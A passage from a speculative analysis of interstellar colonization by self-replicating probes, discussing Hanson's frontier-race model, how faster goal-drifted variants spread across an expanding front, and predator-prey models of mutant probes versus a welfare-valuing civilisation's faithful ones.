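If G were less than 1, each generation would be smaller than the last and the lineage would die out. If G were greater than 1, colonies would launch more probes than they needed to replace themselves. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, with fewer probes, or aim a little farther, where more probes die on the way. They would still replace themselves and would pull ahead of the others. Their descendants would become the new front, and this could repeat until no colony had any probes to spare. At a stable front, G is therefore exactly 1, and on average only one of a colony's probes founds a new colony.

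A made-up example shows how the choices interact. Suppose a colony has the resources to build one probe after 100 years, eight after 200 and 27 after 300, so the number grows as the cube of the time. Suppose also that probes fly at half the speed of light, and that about 3% of the surviving probes are destroyed in each light year of travel.

| Hop in light years | Probes launched | Probes that arrive | Years at the star | Years in flight | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
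|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 1 | 165 | 100 | 18.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 272 | 200 | 21.2% |
| 200 | 403 | 1 | 739 | 400 | 17.6% |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 342 | 200 | 18.4% |

Under these assumptions, a lineage spreads fastest with hops of 100 light years. Shorter hops mean too many stops, and longer ones require so many probes that the colony spends centuries building them. In the last row, the colony waits another 70 years so that two of its probes will arrive. Its lineage doubles every generation, but after a million years it is nearly 28,000 light years behind the lineage that only replaces itself.

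A colony that saves resources for good lives also falls behind. If it reserves 1%, it takes 11 months longer to build the same 20 probes, and after a million years its lineage is about 400 light years behind. A lineage that only carried Shulman's directive to create good lives later, and so lost a trillionth of its speed, would be about two million kilometres behind, or five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

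The model also implies that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the front never launch while their growth rate is still rising. Each doubling of a colony's resources lets it travel the same extra distance, so it gains by waiting as long as the doublings keep coming faster. Hanson suggests that if the first interstellar colonists behave like those at the front, they will not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows.

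### What a tougher probe is worth

Making probes tougher is extremely valuable when most of them are destroyed on the way. Hanson's example is a colony that has to launch a trillion probes for one to arrive. If every light year is equally dangerous, a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving each half of the flight. A probe that is twice as penetrating faces half the risk per light year, so it has the same one-in-a-million chance of surviving the whole flight, and the colony needs to launch only a million. If the colony doubles the probes' penetrating power again, one in a thousand arrives, and a thousand probes are enough.

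In the model, halving the risk replaces A with √A. A colony at the front would therefore spend up to √A times as many resources on each probe, or a million times as many if A is a trillion. The trillion is only an illustration, and the factor is much smaller when fewer probes die. In the example with 20 probes, a probe that was twice as penetrating would be worth about 4.5 plain ones.

With a trillion probes per launch, reducing the risk per light year by 1% would let about 32% more of them arrive. A variant would therefore gain far more from a slightly better shield than from dropping a directive about welfare. A faithful lineage can use the same shield, since everyone in the model has the same technology.

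The assumption of constant risk works at the very front, where every target is free, but fails farther back, where some systems have owners. If the risk were constant there, a probe would always do better to fly on and land later in a less crowded region, so no probe would ever land. Hanson calls this result nonsensical. In his analysis of the region behind the front, probes land only when the risk per light year is rising.

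### Burning the cosmic commons

Small variations in launch times, speeds and the spacing of stars make some colonists fall behind the front. Most of the settled volume will eventually be far behind it, so the behaviour of these colonists largely determines what happens to the universe's resources.

The model treats the colonists' situation as a game. Let U be the value to colonists of having a probe land at a given place and time, and Q the chance that a probe sent there finds a free oasis. A colony chooses its strategy to maximize G × Q × U, with Q and U evaluated where its probes will land. As a lineage falls behind and free oases become scarce, each generation stays longer before launching, accepts more types of oasis, and devotes more resources to finding out which ones are free. If probe hardness is fixed, it also sends more probes at lower speeds. These adjustments help the lineage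 cope with crowding but make it fall farther behind.

Hanson assumes that colonists who fall behind the front keep the preferences of their ancestors there, so they keep trying to return. In his 2008 chapter, he explains that selection would favour this because luck can help a lineage catch up as well as make it fall behind, and lineages that give up too easily lose the descendants who would have made it back. He expects colonists behind the front to seek out risk, such as by giving up a medium speed for a chance of going either much faster or much slower.

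Suppose that being ten light years closer to the front doubles the number of descendants a colony can expect to have there. A colony that expects two can take a gamble with even odds of moving ten light years closer or falling ten light years farther back. It would expect four descendants at the front if it wins and one if it loses, an average of 2.5, so the gamble is better than staying in place.

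"Burning the cosmic commons" means using up unclaimed resources in this race. Each colony turns whatever supports rapid growth into probes, most of the probes die, and the survivors do the same at the next oasis. If a launch slows growth at an oasis, the colonists who remain want to leave as soon as possible. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. The resources left behind might include most starlight and the mass of stars, if exploiting them takes too long to help anyone in the race.

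This could also explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A wave of colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left it quiet, with a few untouched systems like ours. When he announced the paper, Hanson added that such a region should contain many used-up oases and crashed probes. Astronomers might also find an unexpected shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth, and a distant wall of activity where the front is now. In 1998 nobody had looked carefully enough to confirm or rule out these predictions.

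The model gives no estimate of how much of the commons colonists would burn for speed. It could be nearly everything of value in a star system or less than a millionth of it. If the share is small, a civilisation that wants good lives could lose the race and still find most of the universe's energy unused, provided it could settle the abandoned systems.

Sandberg finds that high speed alone need not use many resources. If engineers could turn mass into energy with perfect efficiency, the mass-energy of one solar system could send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the million billion stars in a supercluster, at 96% of the speed of light. Sending enormous numbers of probes could still use up any amount of resources. Sandberg considers this rational only if the journey is so dangerous that hardly any arrive, or if competitors have all reached the same speed limit and launch extra probes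 to improve their chances. Heavy losses are normal at Hanson's front, so how much the colonists use up depends largely on how dangerous space is and how hard they compete.

Shulman pointed out that the motive for burning also weakens as unclaimed space runs out. Suppose colonists who had fallen behind could dismantle a star system for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of getting a probe back to the front. A lineage that wants good lives would do this only while a place at the front was worth more than ten trillion star systems, and near the end of the expansion no place is worth that much.

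### Life at the edge

Hanson's 2008 chapter applies the model to our descendants a million years from now. He estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of them. The chapter covers only those near the edge of a wave of colonization that has been spreading from Earth for hundreds of thousands of years without meeting aliens. Hanson also assumes that no probe can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in one flight, and that developing neighbouring oases together saves little. Even if these assumptions fail, he regards the forecast as a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios.

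Colonists at the edge behave in much the same way because there is little room to depart from the fastest strategy. They choose similar oases, stay for similar lengths of time and launch similar numbers of probes. An outsider might hardly notice the remaining differences, but the colonists could build group identities around them and give the highest status to whoever was closest to the front. They develop each oasis as fast as they can and ignore what happens to it after they launch their probes.

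The best strategy depends on the space around the colonists. When the front curves outward like the surface of a ball, there is more space ahead than behind, so colonists slow down to let more probes survive and fill it. They also slow down at the edge of a galaxy to build up resources for the emptier space beyond, where a dwarf galaxy would be a valuable place to restock.

Competition at the edge could also favour cooperation. Related colonies might form what Hanson calls a thread, a path of settlement through space whose members keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same oasis. Threads that cooperated well would gradually take over more of the front. A faithful lineage should be good at this because its members share a goal.

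The forecast depends on enough generations of colonization, enough variation in colonists' personalities (including their goals and strategies), and enough stability in those personalities from parent to descendant. Accurate digital copying would provide the stability but could remove the variation. If a civilisation launched identical probes and copied their goals almost perfectly, selection would have no variation to act on, and the probes could travel as slowly as their makers liked. But one or two colonists willing to sacrifice everything else to win might be enough to start the race, if it lasted for enough generations.

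### Colonists who stay behind

Some readers of the 1998 paper doubted that the wave would leave empty space behind it. On the mailing list, Eugene Leitl argued that evolution would continue after the front had passed and would favour colonists adapted to staying in one place. David Blenkinsop objected that a rush to the frontier by some colonists was no reason to expect that none would settle.

Hanson agreed that life probably fills every niche eventually, but said this requires two kinds of variation. Some inhabitants of the original system must tend to leave, and some descendants of those who leave must later choose to stop. He guessed that most settlers would come from slower waves with the same origin, and few from changes in the colonists at the front.

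His 1998 paper had allowed for such waves. A second wave could use oases that grow too slowly for the first wave to use, and could come either from the original system or from colonists whose preferences had mutated on the way. A wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would cover only about half as much volume at any given time, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. A welfare-producing lineage could take part in a slower wave, but only if the first wave left something useful behind and undefended.

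Hanson's 2008 account gave colonists from the front a larger role in filling the settled region. He pointed out that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far behind the front, to colonists who give up the race. For example, a launch might leave a little unused at an oasis, and those who remain could develop it.

A few such settlers would change the region completely. If some stayed at every oasis, all the oases would soon be well developed. If they stayed at only a few, those oases would grow and send probes to the abandoned ones nearby, and developing the whole region would take only a little longer. Hanson assumes that seizing a developed oasis uses more resources than it gains, so the first settlers could keep theirs indefinitely.

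The mix of colonists that fills a region therefore depends on who passed through it first and who left settlers behind. A type's share of the region is proportional to its share of the front times the fraction of oases where it leaves settlers who can hold the oasis and spread to others nearby. Suppose Locusts make up 90% of the front and leave such settlers at one oasis in a thousand, while faithful colonists make up 10% and leave them at one in ten. The products are 0.0009 and 0.01, so the faithful colonists would eventually fill about 92% of the region. Settlers who start earlier can also claim more of the abandoned oases around them.

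Selection at the front works against leaving settlers behind, because a lineage could use those resources for another attempt to catch up. But the effect is weak, since an oasis far behind the front is unlikely to affect the race. Hanson concludes that the settlers' behaviour could be somewhat arbitrary and depend on details of how colonists encode and vary their strategies. These details would determine what happens in most of the settled volume for a long time. Selection among the settlers might eventually favour some types over others, but he leaves that possibility aside.

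Arbitrary behaviour could be good or bad for a welfare-producing civilisation. Mutations might produce settlers that build nothing of value, and selection at the front would do little to correct them, but it would also do little to remove an instruction to leave behind settlers who create good lives. How accurately the civilisation copied its goals would therefore matter more than how well its settlers' plans served the race to expand.

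### The role of many short hops

In Hanson's model, it takes many generations for the fastest strategies to take over the front and for colonists who fall behind to inherit a strong drive to catch up. Sandberg notes that selection has much less time to work when hops are long and generations are few. In the made-up example, a lineage that reserves 1% of its resources loses 11 months per generation, which adds up to less than three years after three generations and about 1,900 years after a million years of short hops.

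Other results still hold with a few long hops. Halving a constant risk per light year replaces A with its square root, and empty systems go to whoever arrives first. The formula for the settlers' shares also applies, but the shares at the front would stay close to the mix that the civilisation launched. A civilisation could also decide to race as hard as possible from the start, without any selection.

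How far probes can fly in one hop depends on the risk of destruction per light year. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If each light year destroyed 3% of the probes still flying, the number of probes a civilisation would have to launch for one to arrive would have more than 32,000 digits. For one in 20 to survive the flight, the risk per light year would have to be about one in 800,000.

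## How far a faster variant can spread in a finite universe

Shulman's case for the Eudaimonians depends on the race ending before a tiny difference in speed can matter. If they travel one part in a trillion slower than the Locusts, they are only 0.01 light years behind after ten billion light years, but a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years. By then the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken nearly everything, although the Eudaimonians might keep a sphere billions of light years across. Shulman wrote that any speed penalty would be too much if there were unlimited free resources in every direction.

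Cosmic expansion limits how far a probe can travel. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light years, for travel at the speed of light. Probes that are launched once and then coast don't get as far. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that they reach 4.0 billion light years if launched at 50% of the speed of light, 7.6 billion at 80% and 13.3 billion at 99%. A race between fast probes can therefore cover at most about ten billion light years.

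### How a faster variant widens its sector

A variant that arises on the front can also spread sideways, into space its slower neighbours would otherwise have settled. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (Korolev, Müller and colleagues, 2012) gives the geometry for flat colonies of microbes, and *Spatial evolution of tumors with successive driver mutations* (Antal, Krapivsky and Nowak, 2013) gives it for a growing ball of tumour cells. Both models assume that each type spreads at a constant speed and that neither can enter territory the other holds.

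Let v be the speed of the faithful probes and v* the speed of the variant. At the border between them, the variant can advance a distance v* dt in a short time dt. It must move outward by v dt to keep up with the front. By Pythagoras's theorem, that leaves it a sideways movement of √(v*² − v²) dt. On a ball of radius r, a sideways movement of r dθ widens the variant's sector by the angle dθ. Since the radius grows by dr = v dt,

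r dθ/dr = √((v*/v)² − 1)

Adding this up from the radius r₀, where the variant arose, gives

θ = √((v*/v)² − 1) × ln(r/r₀)

Here θ is the angle, seen from home, between the middle of the sector and its border. The sector covers a fraction (1 − cos θ)/2 of the whole front.

For small advantages, the sideways speed grows with the square root of the advantage, so a variant that is only 1% faster spreads sideways at 14% of the front's speed. The table shows the share of the front it would hold when the radius reaches ten billion light years.

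| Speed advantage | Variant arises 10 light years from home | 100,000 light years | 1 billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a trillion | 2 in ten billion | 7 in 100 billion | 3 in a trillion |
| one in a million | 0.02% | 0.007% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99% | 53% | 2.6% |

Shulman's argument therefore works very well for the penalty he had in mind but fails for a penalty of 1%. Penalties between these two are easy to imagine. In the made-up example of Hanson's model, for instance, reserving 1% of each colony's resources for good lives slowed a lineage by about 0.2%. A single variant that arose near home and dropped the reserve would end up with about a third of the front.

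A variant's sector widens with the logarithm of the front's size, so early variants are much more dangerous than late ones. The sector widens by the same angle when the front grows from 10 to 100 light years as when it grows from one billion to ten billion light years. A civilisation that inspects its colonies closely for the first few thousand years would therefore remove the variants that could do the most harm.

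Selection is also far slower on an expanding front than in the two-type formula, which lets every agent grow regardless of its location. With hops of ten light years, a front needs a billion generations to travel ten billion light years. Over that time, a growth advantage of one in a million would compound in the two-type formula to a factor with more than 400 digits, and the variant would take over completely. A speed advantage of the same size would win the variant 0.02% of the front, because it can take new ground only along its border.

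Even with a 1% speed advantage, a variant that arose at ten light years would not completely surround the faithful lineage. Its sector would reach all the way round the ball, with θ equal to π, only at 42 billion light years, far beyond the limit. A variant that was 50% faster would surround the lineage at 166 light years from the same starting point.

The speed of light limits how much faster a variant can be. If the faithful probes already average 99% of light speed, a variant can be at most about 1% faster. If they average 99.99%, it can be at most 0.01% faster, which would gain it no more than 2% of the front. These averages include the time spent building at each stop, so a variant could also gain by building faster.

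The formula leaves out the expansion of space and the gaps between stars. Expansion slows both types in the same proportion if they keep relaunching at their usual speeds, so it mainly limits how long the faster variant can gain ground. The gaps matter because a front ten light years from home contains only a handful of systems, so a variant that held one of them might start with a tenth of the front instead of a single point. With a speed advantage of one in a trillion, it would finish with that tenth plus about nine millionths of the front, so nearly all of its territory would come from its early position.

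Such models often simplify the spread to a growing ball. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes David Kipping's model, which does this for probes that spread between galaxies. The ball can represent either a literal front or a dense volley of probes aimed in all directions. Kipping leaves out mutation to keep the model simple.

### Two civilisations side by side

Shulman's Locusts started from a neighbouring star rather than on the Eudaimonians' front. Korolev and colleagues also analysed this case, as a collision between two colonies founded a distance l apart. The border between them curves around the slower colony. By their formula, the faster colony completely surrounds the slower one when the slower one has travelled a distance equal to l divided by the speed advantage.

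For civilisations ten light years apart and an advantage of one in a trillion, that distance is ten trillion light years, a thousand times the distance available. The true figure is much larger, because the formula assumes that the faster side can cross territory the slower one already holds. If the Locusts have to go around it, the sector geometry implies that they hold about 50.0005% of the front after ten billion light years. Shulman's assumption of an even split is therefore a very good approximation.

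### Many variants on one front

A civilisation that settles space star by star would make an enormous number of copies, and several variants might arise. Antal and colleagues calculated how much of a growing ball keeps its original type when faster variants keep appearing at random places on the surface. When the speed advantage a is small, their result simplifies to

faithful share of the front ≈ e^(−Na/9)

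where N is the expected number of variants that have arisen and established themselves. The faithful lineage loses half the front when N reaches about 6.2/a. That takes about 620 variants with an advantage of 1%, or six trillion with an advantage of one in a trillion.

Most variants would never establish themselves, because on a front where each colony founds only one new colony on average, bad luck soon ends most new lineages, even those with an advantage. In *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers*, Lavrentovich and Nelson (2014) calculated a single mutant cell's probability of survival on the surface of a ball and checked it against simulated colonies with a radius of up to 170 cells. On a very large front, the probability was roughly the mutant's advantage divided by 0.6, a number that reflects the strength of random effects in their simulations.

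This greatly changes the outcome. If we again assume that one copy in 10^15 goes wrong, 4 × 10^20 replications produce 400,000 variants. The table uses the 0.6 from the simulated cells, since nobody knows the equivalent for probes.

| Speed advantage | Variants' share if all 400,000 survive | Expected survivors | Variants' share with that many survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 4% | fewer than one | practically none |
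| 0.1% | practically all | 670 | 7% |
| 1% | practically all | 6,600 | 99.9% |

Chance can also help a variant that has no advantage. Lavrentovich and Nelson compared growing balls of cells with balls of fixed size whose surface cells replace one another. At a starting radius of ten cells, a mutant with no advantage was at least 100 times as likely to survive on the growing ball. The borders of a mutant's patch wander at random, and the patch disappears if they meet. On a growing ball, the stretching surface carries the borders apart, so a patch that survives the early period is usually safe.

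Applied to probes, their formula implies that a variant that arises 100 hops from home and is exactly as fast as its neighbours has about a 1 in 60 chance of leaving descendants at the front permanently. If it does, they will hold about 1/2,000 of the front on average. A faithful lineage could therefore permanently lose territory to a variant with no selective advantage.

### A few long hops instead of many short ones

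All these figures assume that settlement advances in short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose that a civilisation launch probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe would build launchers on arrival and send probes to all the stars around it, so most stars would be only two launches from home.

"Eternity in six hours" argues that one solar system could supply everything needed to send probes to other galaxies. In its plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the material to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that accelerate the probes, so the probes need rockets only to slow down. For payloads of 30 grams, the most demanding of the paper's main options sends two 15-ton fusion probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. This uses six hours of the Sun's output.

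Long hops don't greatly reduce the number of errors, because every star still needs a probe, but they change when the errors happen. An error rate of one bad copy in 10^15 would still produce about 400,000 variants among the probes sent to individual stars. Each would have a single star and no empty systems left to settle. A variant could take a whole galaxy only if the error occurred in one of the 4.1 billion probes that founded a galaxy's first colony, and the chance of any such error is about four in a million.

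Even if variants had no advantage, about one lineage in a million at the front would have changed its goals after a billion short hops. With the same chance of change per hop, the figure after two long hops is two in 10^15. Selection also has little effect over two long hops, because a variant that grows 1% faster gains only about 2% in two generations.

Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilisation could more easily keep its colonies to a common purpose if they were all at most two steps away. They assume a probe's contents stay inert during the flight, but a goal system that kept learning over a flight of billions of years could change a great deal in one generation.

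Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also depends on how much dust there is between galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of just over a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy one of their probes. The number of probes a civilisation must launch for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of such grains. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate 31, which they round up to 40. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the same formula would give about 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. They concede that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then be problematic. Civilisations might have to use shorter hops, which would add generations in which selection could act.

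Stopping on the way also extends the range of slower probes, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands, and relaunching restores that speed. Armstrong calculated for Sandberg that a probe travelling at 50% of the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years, which multiplies the volume within reach by more than six. Continuous acceleration would add only a little more. Fifty such stops would let a variant with a 1% growth advantage multiply about 64% more than the faithful lineage, so a civilisation with slow probes would have to weigh the extra territory against stronger selection for such variants.

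### Races between unequal groups

A faster group can win through greater initial resources as well as through selection among many similar colonies. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time, one with more resources than the other. He assumes that both convert matter into energy perfectly and that nobody can take a claimed system. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations but uses its extra resources for speed, so it arrives first everywhere.

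For example, if the poorer group turns half its matter into probes and uses the other half as launch energy, its probes travel at 87% of the speed of light. A group with twice as much matter could build the same probes and launch them at 97%. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the faster probes would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 122 million years earlier.

The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but a rival that knew the plan could do the same. The group would therefore benefit from keeping its targets secret and choosing them at random. Extra resources stop helping once both groups travel as fast as dust and radiation allow, and which group reaches each target first then depends on luck.

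This result favours a faithful lineage that discovers a variant early. A new variant might control one star system while the faithful lineage controls thousands. By pooling their resources, the faithful colonies could beat the variant to every target they knew it wanted. Colonies at Hanson's front act independently, so they would not get this advantage from their numbers.

A group that starts with less can still win if its rival launches too soon. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a target 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch. It wins only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering resources. The richer group could have prevented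 this by claiming the nearby systems itself.

Sandberg also gives a rule for when to wait for better technology. If a probe could leave now at speed v₁, or after a delay d at a higher speed v₂, waiting gets it to a target at distance L sooner when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

On a trip of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, going faster by one part in a billion saves about a year, so it is worth waiting up to a year for that improvement. Competing groups might therefore all delay launching until their technology stopped improving. The richest group would then win, so a weaker one might prefer to leave early and in secret.

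The rule also shows how long a civilisation could delay launch to check its probes' goals without losing much territory. If it waited 1,000 years and used the time to make its probes a millionth faster, they would catch up with those of a rival that had launched immediately after travelling about a billion light years. The rival would reach everything nearer first, but that is only 0.1% of the volume within ten billion light years.

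### What happens on living fronts

Nobody can test these models on probes, but microbes spread across a dish in a similar way. Korolev and colleagues grew ordinary baker's yeast alongside a mutant that grew faster because it had lost a mating system that slowed growth. As the theory predicts, the borders between the strains followed logarithmic spirals in round colonies and arcs of circles where two colonies collided. From the curves in nine collisions, the researchers estimated that the mutant was 17% faster, close to its 18% growth advantage in shaken liquid. From sectors in 24 round colonies, they estimated 23%. They suspect that the mutant also grew on top of its rival, which a flat model leaves out.

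These results support the geometry of the sector formula for advantages of that size. They provide little evidence about an advantage of one in a trillion, which would be undetectable in a yeast colony because of random variation.

Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, showed how strongly chance can affect which strain occupies an expanding front. They mixed equal amounts of two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, identical except for the colour of a fluorescent protein, and put a drop containing about a million cells on a plate of nutrients. Over four days, the mixture separated into a few large sectors, each a single colour. In further tests, they found no difference in growth rate between bacteria from the sectors and the original strain.

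Only a band about 70 micrometres wide at the colony's edge was still growing, so a small number of cells produced all the cells that later spread outward, and luck did not average out as it normally would among a million cells. Another colony started from about a thousand cells. Only 5% of them were one colour, yet two patches of that colour grew into sectors that reached the edge. Yeast colonies also separated into sectors, but kept more of them because the borders between sectors wandered less.

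Probes that advance in short hops should form sectors for the same reason, since the systems at the edge supply all the later settlers. The comparison fails for probes aimed directly at separate galaxies, because they would not compete for neighbouring space in this way.

Uneven terrain makes chance more important. Möbius, Murray and Nelson (2015), in *How Obstacles Perturb Population Fronts and Alter Their Genetic Structure*, used an inkjet printer to print lawns of bacteria with isolated obstacles and let a virus spread through them. The obstacles bent the front for a long time and strengthened the effect of chance on which types were carried forward. The voids between clusters of galaxies might do the same to a front of probes, and a variant that happened to arise beside a void could take over all the territory beyond it.

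Chance can also carry harmful mutations forward. In a well-mixed population, selection removes a slower type exponentially fast. Korolev and colleagues found that selection takes much longer on a front, where the slower type's sector narrows steadily if the front is straight but only with the logarithm of the radius if it is round. Lavrentovich and Nelson expect slower mutants on a growing ball to die out eventually, though perhaps only after a very long time.

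This is mostly good news for a welfare-producing civilisation, because its own probes may be the slower type. Suppose Locusts surround a faithful sector that extends ten degrees on either side of its middle. If the faithful probes are 0.1% slower, the sector closes when the front has grown about 50-fold. If they are slower by one part in a million, the front would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^53, so the sector would easily outlast the expansion. Damaged probes that were only slightly slower than the civilisation's own would survive in the same way, so it could not rely on the race to eliminate them.

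Cane toads show how fast selection can work when there is plenty of variation. The biologist Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that the toads' front in Australia was advancing about five times as fast as when people introduced them some 70 years earlier. Toads at the front also had longer legs than toads in long-settled areas. The toads varied from the start and had room to get faster. Probes that carry identical goals and already travel close to the physical speed limit would have neither advantage. A civilisation that launched many different designs, or let each colony redesign its probes, would be more like the toads, and even a few dozen generations might change which goals were common at the front.

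## Predation and defence in settled regions

A variant that arises behind the front can take resources from other probes by breaking them up for material or by seizing whole systems. Faithful probes are most vulnerable once the race is over and they turn from expansion to creating good lives.

In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes would stop exploring and hunt the others, which would keep the total number low. Three later papers examine whether this could explain why astronomers have seen no alien probes. They model the number of probes but not their goals, so a result can answer the astronomers' question without showing which goals end up in control of the galaxy.

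### Outrunning the predators

In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley replies to Chyba and Hand that predators can reduce a population only if they can catch it. Animals rest, sleep and wander, which gives their predators a chance, whereas probes fly away from home at top speed. Wiley assumes that one probe cannot chase down another between the stars, so a predator has to attack while its prey is at a star building copies. But the predator must also stop to build copies, so it does not catch up. A predator that stopped less often could overtake the probes heading in one direction, but the rest would still escape.

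Wiley pictures the faithful probes as a disk spreading out from home, and the predators as a second disk that starts later, somewhere inside the first. If both grow at the same speed, the second disk never covers all of the first. Predators could still cast a "shadow", a region beyond their starting point that the faithful probes never reach. If predators arose at enough places around home, they could enclose the faithful probes completely. Wiley thinks this is unlikely because it would take many separate mutations, and careful copying should make even one rare.

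This argument holds only while the prey keep moving. Wiley concedes that the galaxy has an edge, and that predators would eventually wipe out the original probes there if they always killed their prey and the prey had no defence. He sees no reason, however, to assume that the prey would be defenceless. The edge hardly matters to astronomers, because probes would have visited almost every star by then, but it matters a great deal to a civilisation that wants to settle and create good lives.

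Cosmic expansion would also put some galaxies beyond the reach of a predator that started late. Suppose a predator arises at home a million years after the faithful probes launch and spreads as fast as they do. By Ord's estimate, about three galaxies move out of reach each year, so the predator would be unable to reach only about three million of the 4.1 billion galaxies within range at launch. It would arrive at each of the others a million years after the faithful probes, which would have that time to prepare a defence.

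### Predators that starve without prey

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled what happens when predators and prey share the same stars. He thinks that taking another probe apart is probably the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself. His model builds on the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard description of predators and prey in biology. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators, the equations are

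dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The originals multiply at the rate α, and predators remove them at the rate βxy, which is proportional to both populations. The predators gain δxy from these encounters and die at the rate γ. When predators are numerous, they eat most of the originals and then starve. The originals then recover, and the cycle starts again.

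Forgan applied a version of these equations to each of 500 simulated stars in the part of the Milky Way that seems most suitable for life. In the basic run, he limited each star to 20,000 original probes and let both kinds of probe travel between neighbouring stars. The populations rose and fell with a period of about nine million years, then settled at steady levels. When he varied the stars' resources, the originals' growth rate or the traffic between stars, the oscillations often continued, but large numbers of originals survived. Forgan concluded that predators cannot explain the missing alien probes.

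The same simulation is alarming for a civilisation that cares which probes hold the stars. Setting dy/dt to zero shows that the originals level off at γ/δ, which is 1,000 per star with Forgan's numbers. That is a twentieth of what each star could support, and about 430 predators per star are enough to keep them there. The level depends only on how quickly predators die and how much they gain from their prey, so if the originals copied themselves faster or found richer stars, they would feed more predators without becoming more numerous.

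The originals survive because Forgan's predators eat only originals, so the predators soon die when prey is scarce. Forgan also assumes that no star ever runs out of raw material. He adds that the originals might reach higher numbers if the predators also ate one another.

### Predators that also use raw material

A fox cannot live on grass, but a mutated probe could probably still build copies from asteroids, as its ancestors did. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that a mutation would have to be very specific to give a probe an appetite for its relatives and remove this ability at the same time. They therefore let predators grow on raw material, and also let originals turn into predators at a steady rate:

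dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Number of original probes | starts at 300 |
| y | Number of predators | starts at 300 |
| α | Rate at which originals multiply | 1 |
| β | Rate at which each unit of predators removes originals | 0.5 |
| δ | Rate at which predators multiply for each unit of originals | 0.1 |
| γ | Rate at which predators die | 0.2 |
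| A | Rate at which predators multiply using raw material | 0.95 |
| B | Rate at which originals mutate into predators | 0.01 |

The units of population and time are arbitrary, since nobody knows the real values. Taking x out of the upper equation as a common factor gives

dx/dt = x(α − B − βy)

The originals decline when the bracket is negative, which happens once the predators pass

y = (α − B)/β = (1 − 0.01)/0.5 = 1.98

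The predators are certain to pass this level, because raw material alone lets them grow at a rate of A − γ = 0.75, however few originals are left. A predator population that began at 0.01 units would reach it within about seven units of time, and the originals could double at most ten times in that time. After that, the originals decline faster as the predators multiply. In Chen and colleagues' example, the predators start far above 1.98, so the originals decline from the start. The originals also die out if B is zero and the mutation happened only once.

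The result depends on A being larger than γ. If predators cannot sustain themselves on raw material, both kinds survive. With A at zero and the other values unchanged, the originals would fluctuate around 1.9 units and the predators around 1.98. Even then, the originals might not be safe in practice. Chen and colleagues mention the "attofox" problem, in which the equations let a population recover from numbers so small that a real one would have died out.

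A might well be small behind the front, because other probes already own the raw material there. Predators would then do best in regions that the race had left half empty, and worse in regions where colonists had stayed and developed every system.

Chen and colleagues' equations have no term for active defence. Predators always gain from an encounter, and the originals never destroy a predator. Chen and colleagues mention only in their closing discussion, as a science-fiction possibility, that a civilisation might program its probes to evade enemies or defend themselves.

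A term for defence can reverse the result. Suppose the originals destroy predators at a rate of 0.6xy, slightly higher than the 0.5xy at which predators destroy them. The predators' equation becomes

dy/dt = 0.1xy − 0.6xy + 0.75y + 0.01x

With 300 units of originals, the predators would now stay at about 0.02 units, a hundredth of the level at which the originals begin to decline. New mutations would only replace the predators that the originals destroyed. But if the predators were numerous and the originals few, the originals would still die out, so the defence has to begin while predators are rare.

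Chen and colleagues advise engineers not to build in a switch that disables a probe when it stops recognising its relatives. They fear that linking feeding to recognition would make predators more likely to eat only the originals. The population would then rise and fall instead of growing exponentially, and they assume the builders want exponential growth.

A civilisation that wants good lives has the opposite interest, because it would prefer a few faithful probes to a galaxy full of predators. Even an unreliable switch would raise the predators' death rate. If γ were 2 instead of 0.2, the originals in the example would survive at about ten units.

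A predator in this model is a probe that treats its relatives as raw material, but it may still care about welfare. It could consume them all and then create good lives. The extinction of the original probes is a disaster for the civilisation only if the predators' other goals have changed too.

### The price of taking a settled system

These equations treat probes as food. A developed star system has factories, energy and probably weapons, so capturing one is more like a siege than a hunt. In his 2008 forecast, Hanson assumes that even very patient invaders use more resources than they gain, because interstellar travel takes so many resources. He leaves out any predators and parasites that might live behind the front, since their ecology would be too complex.

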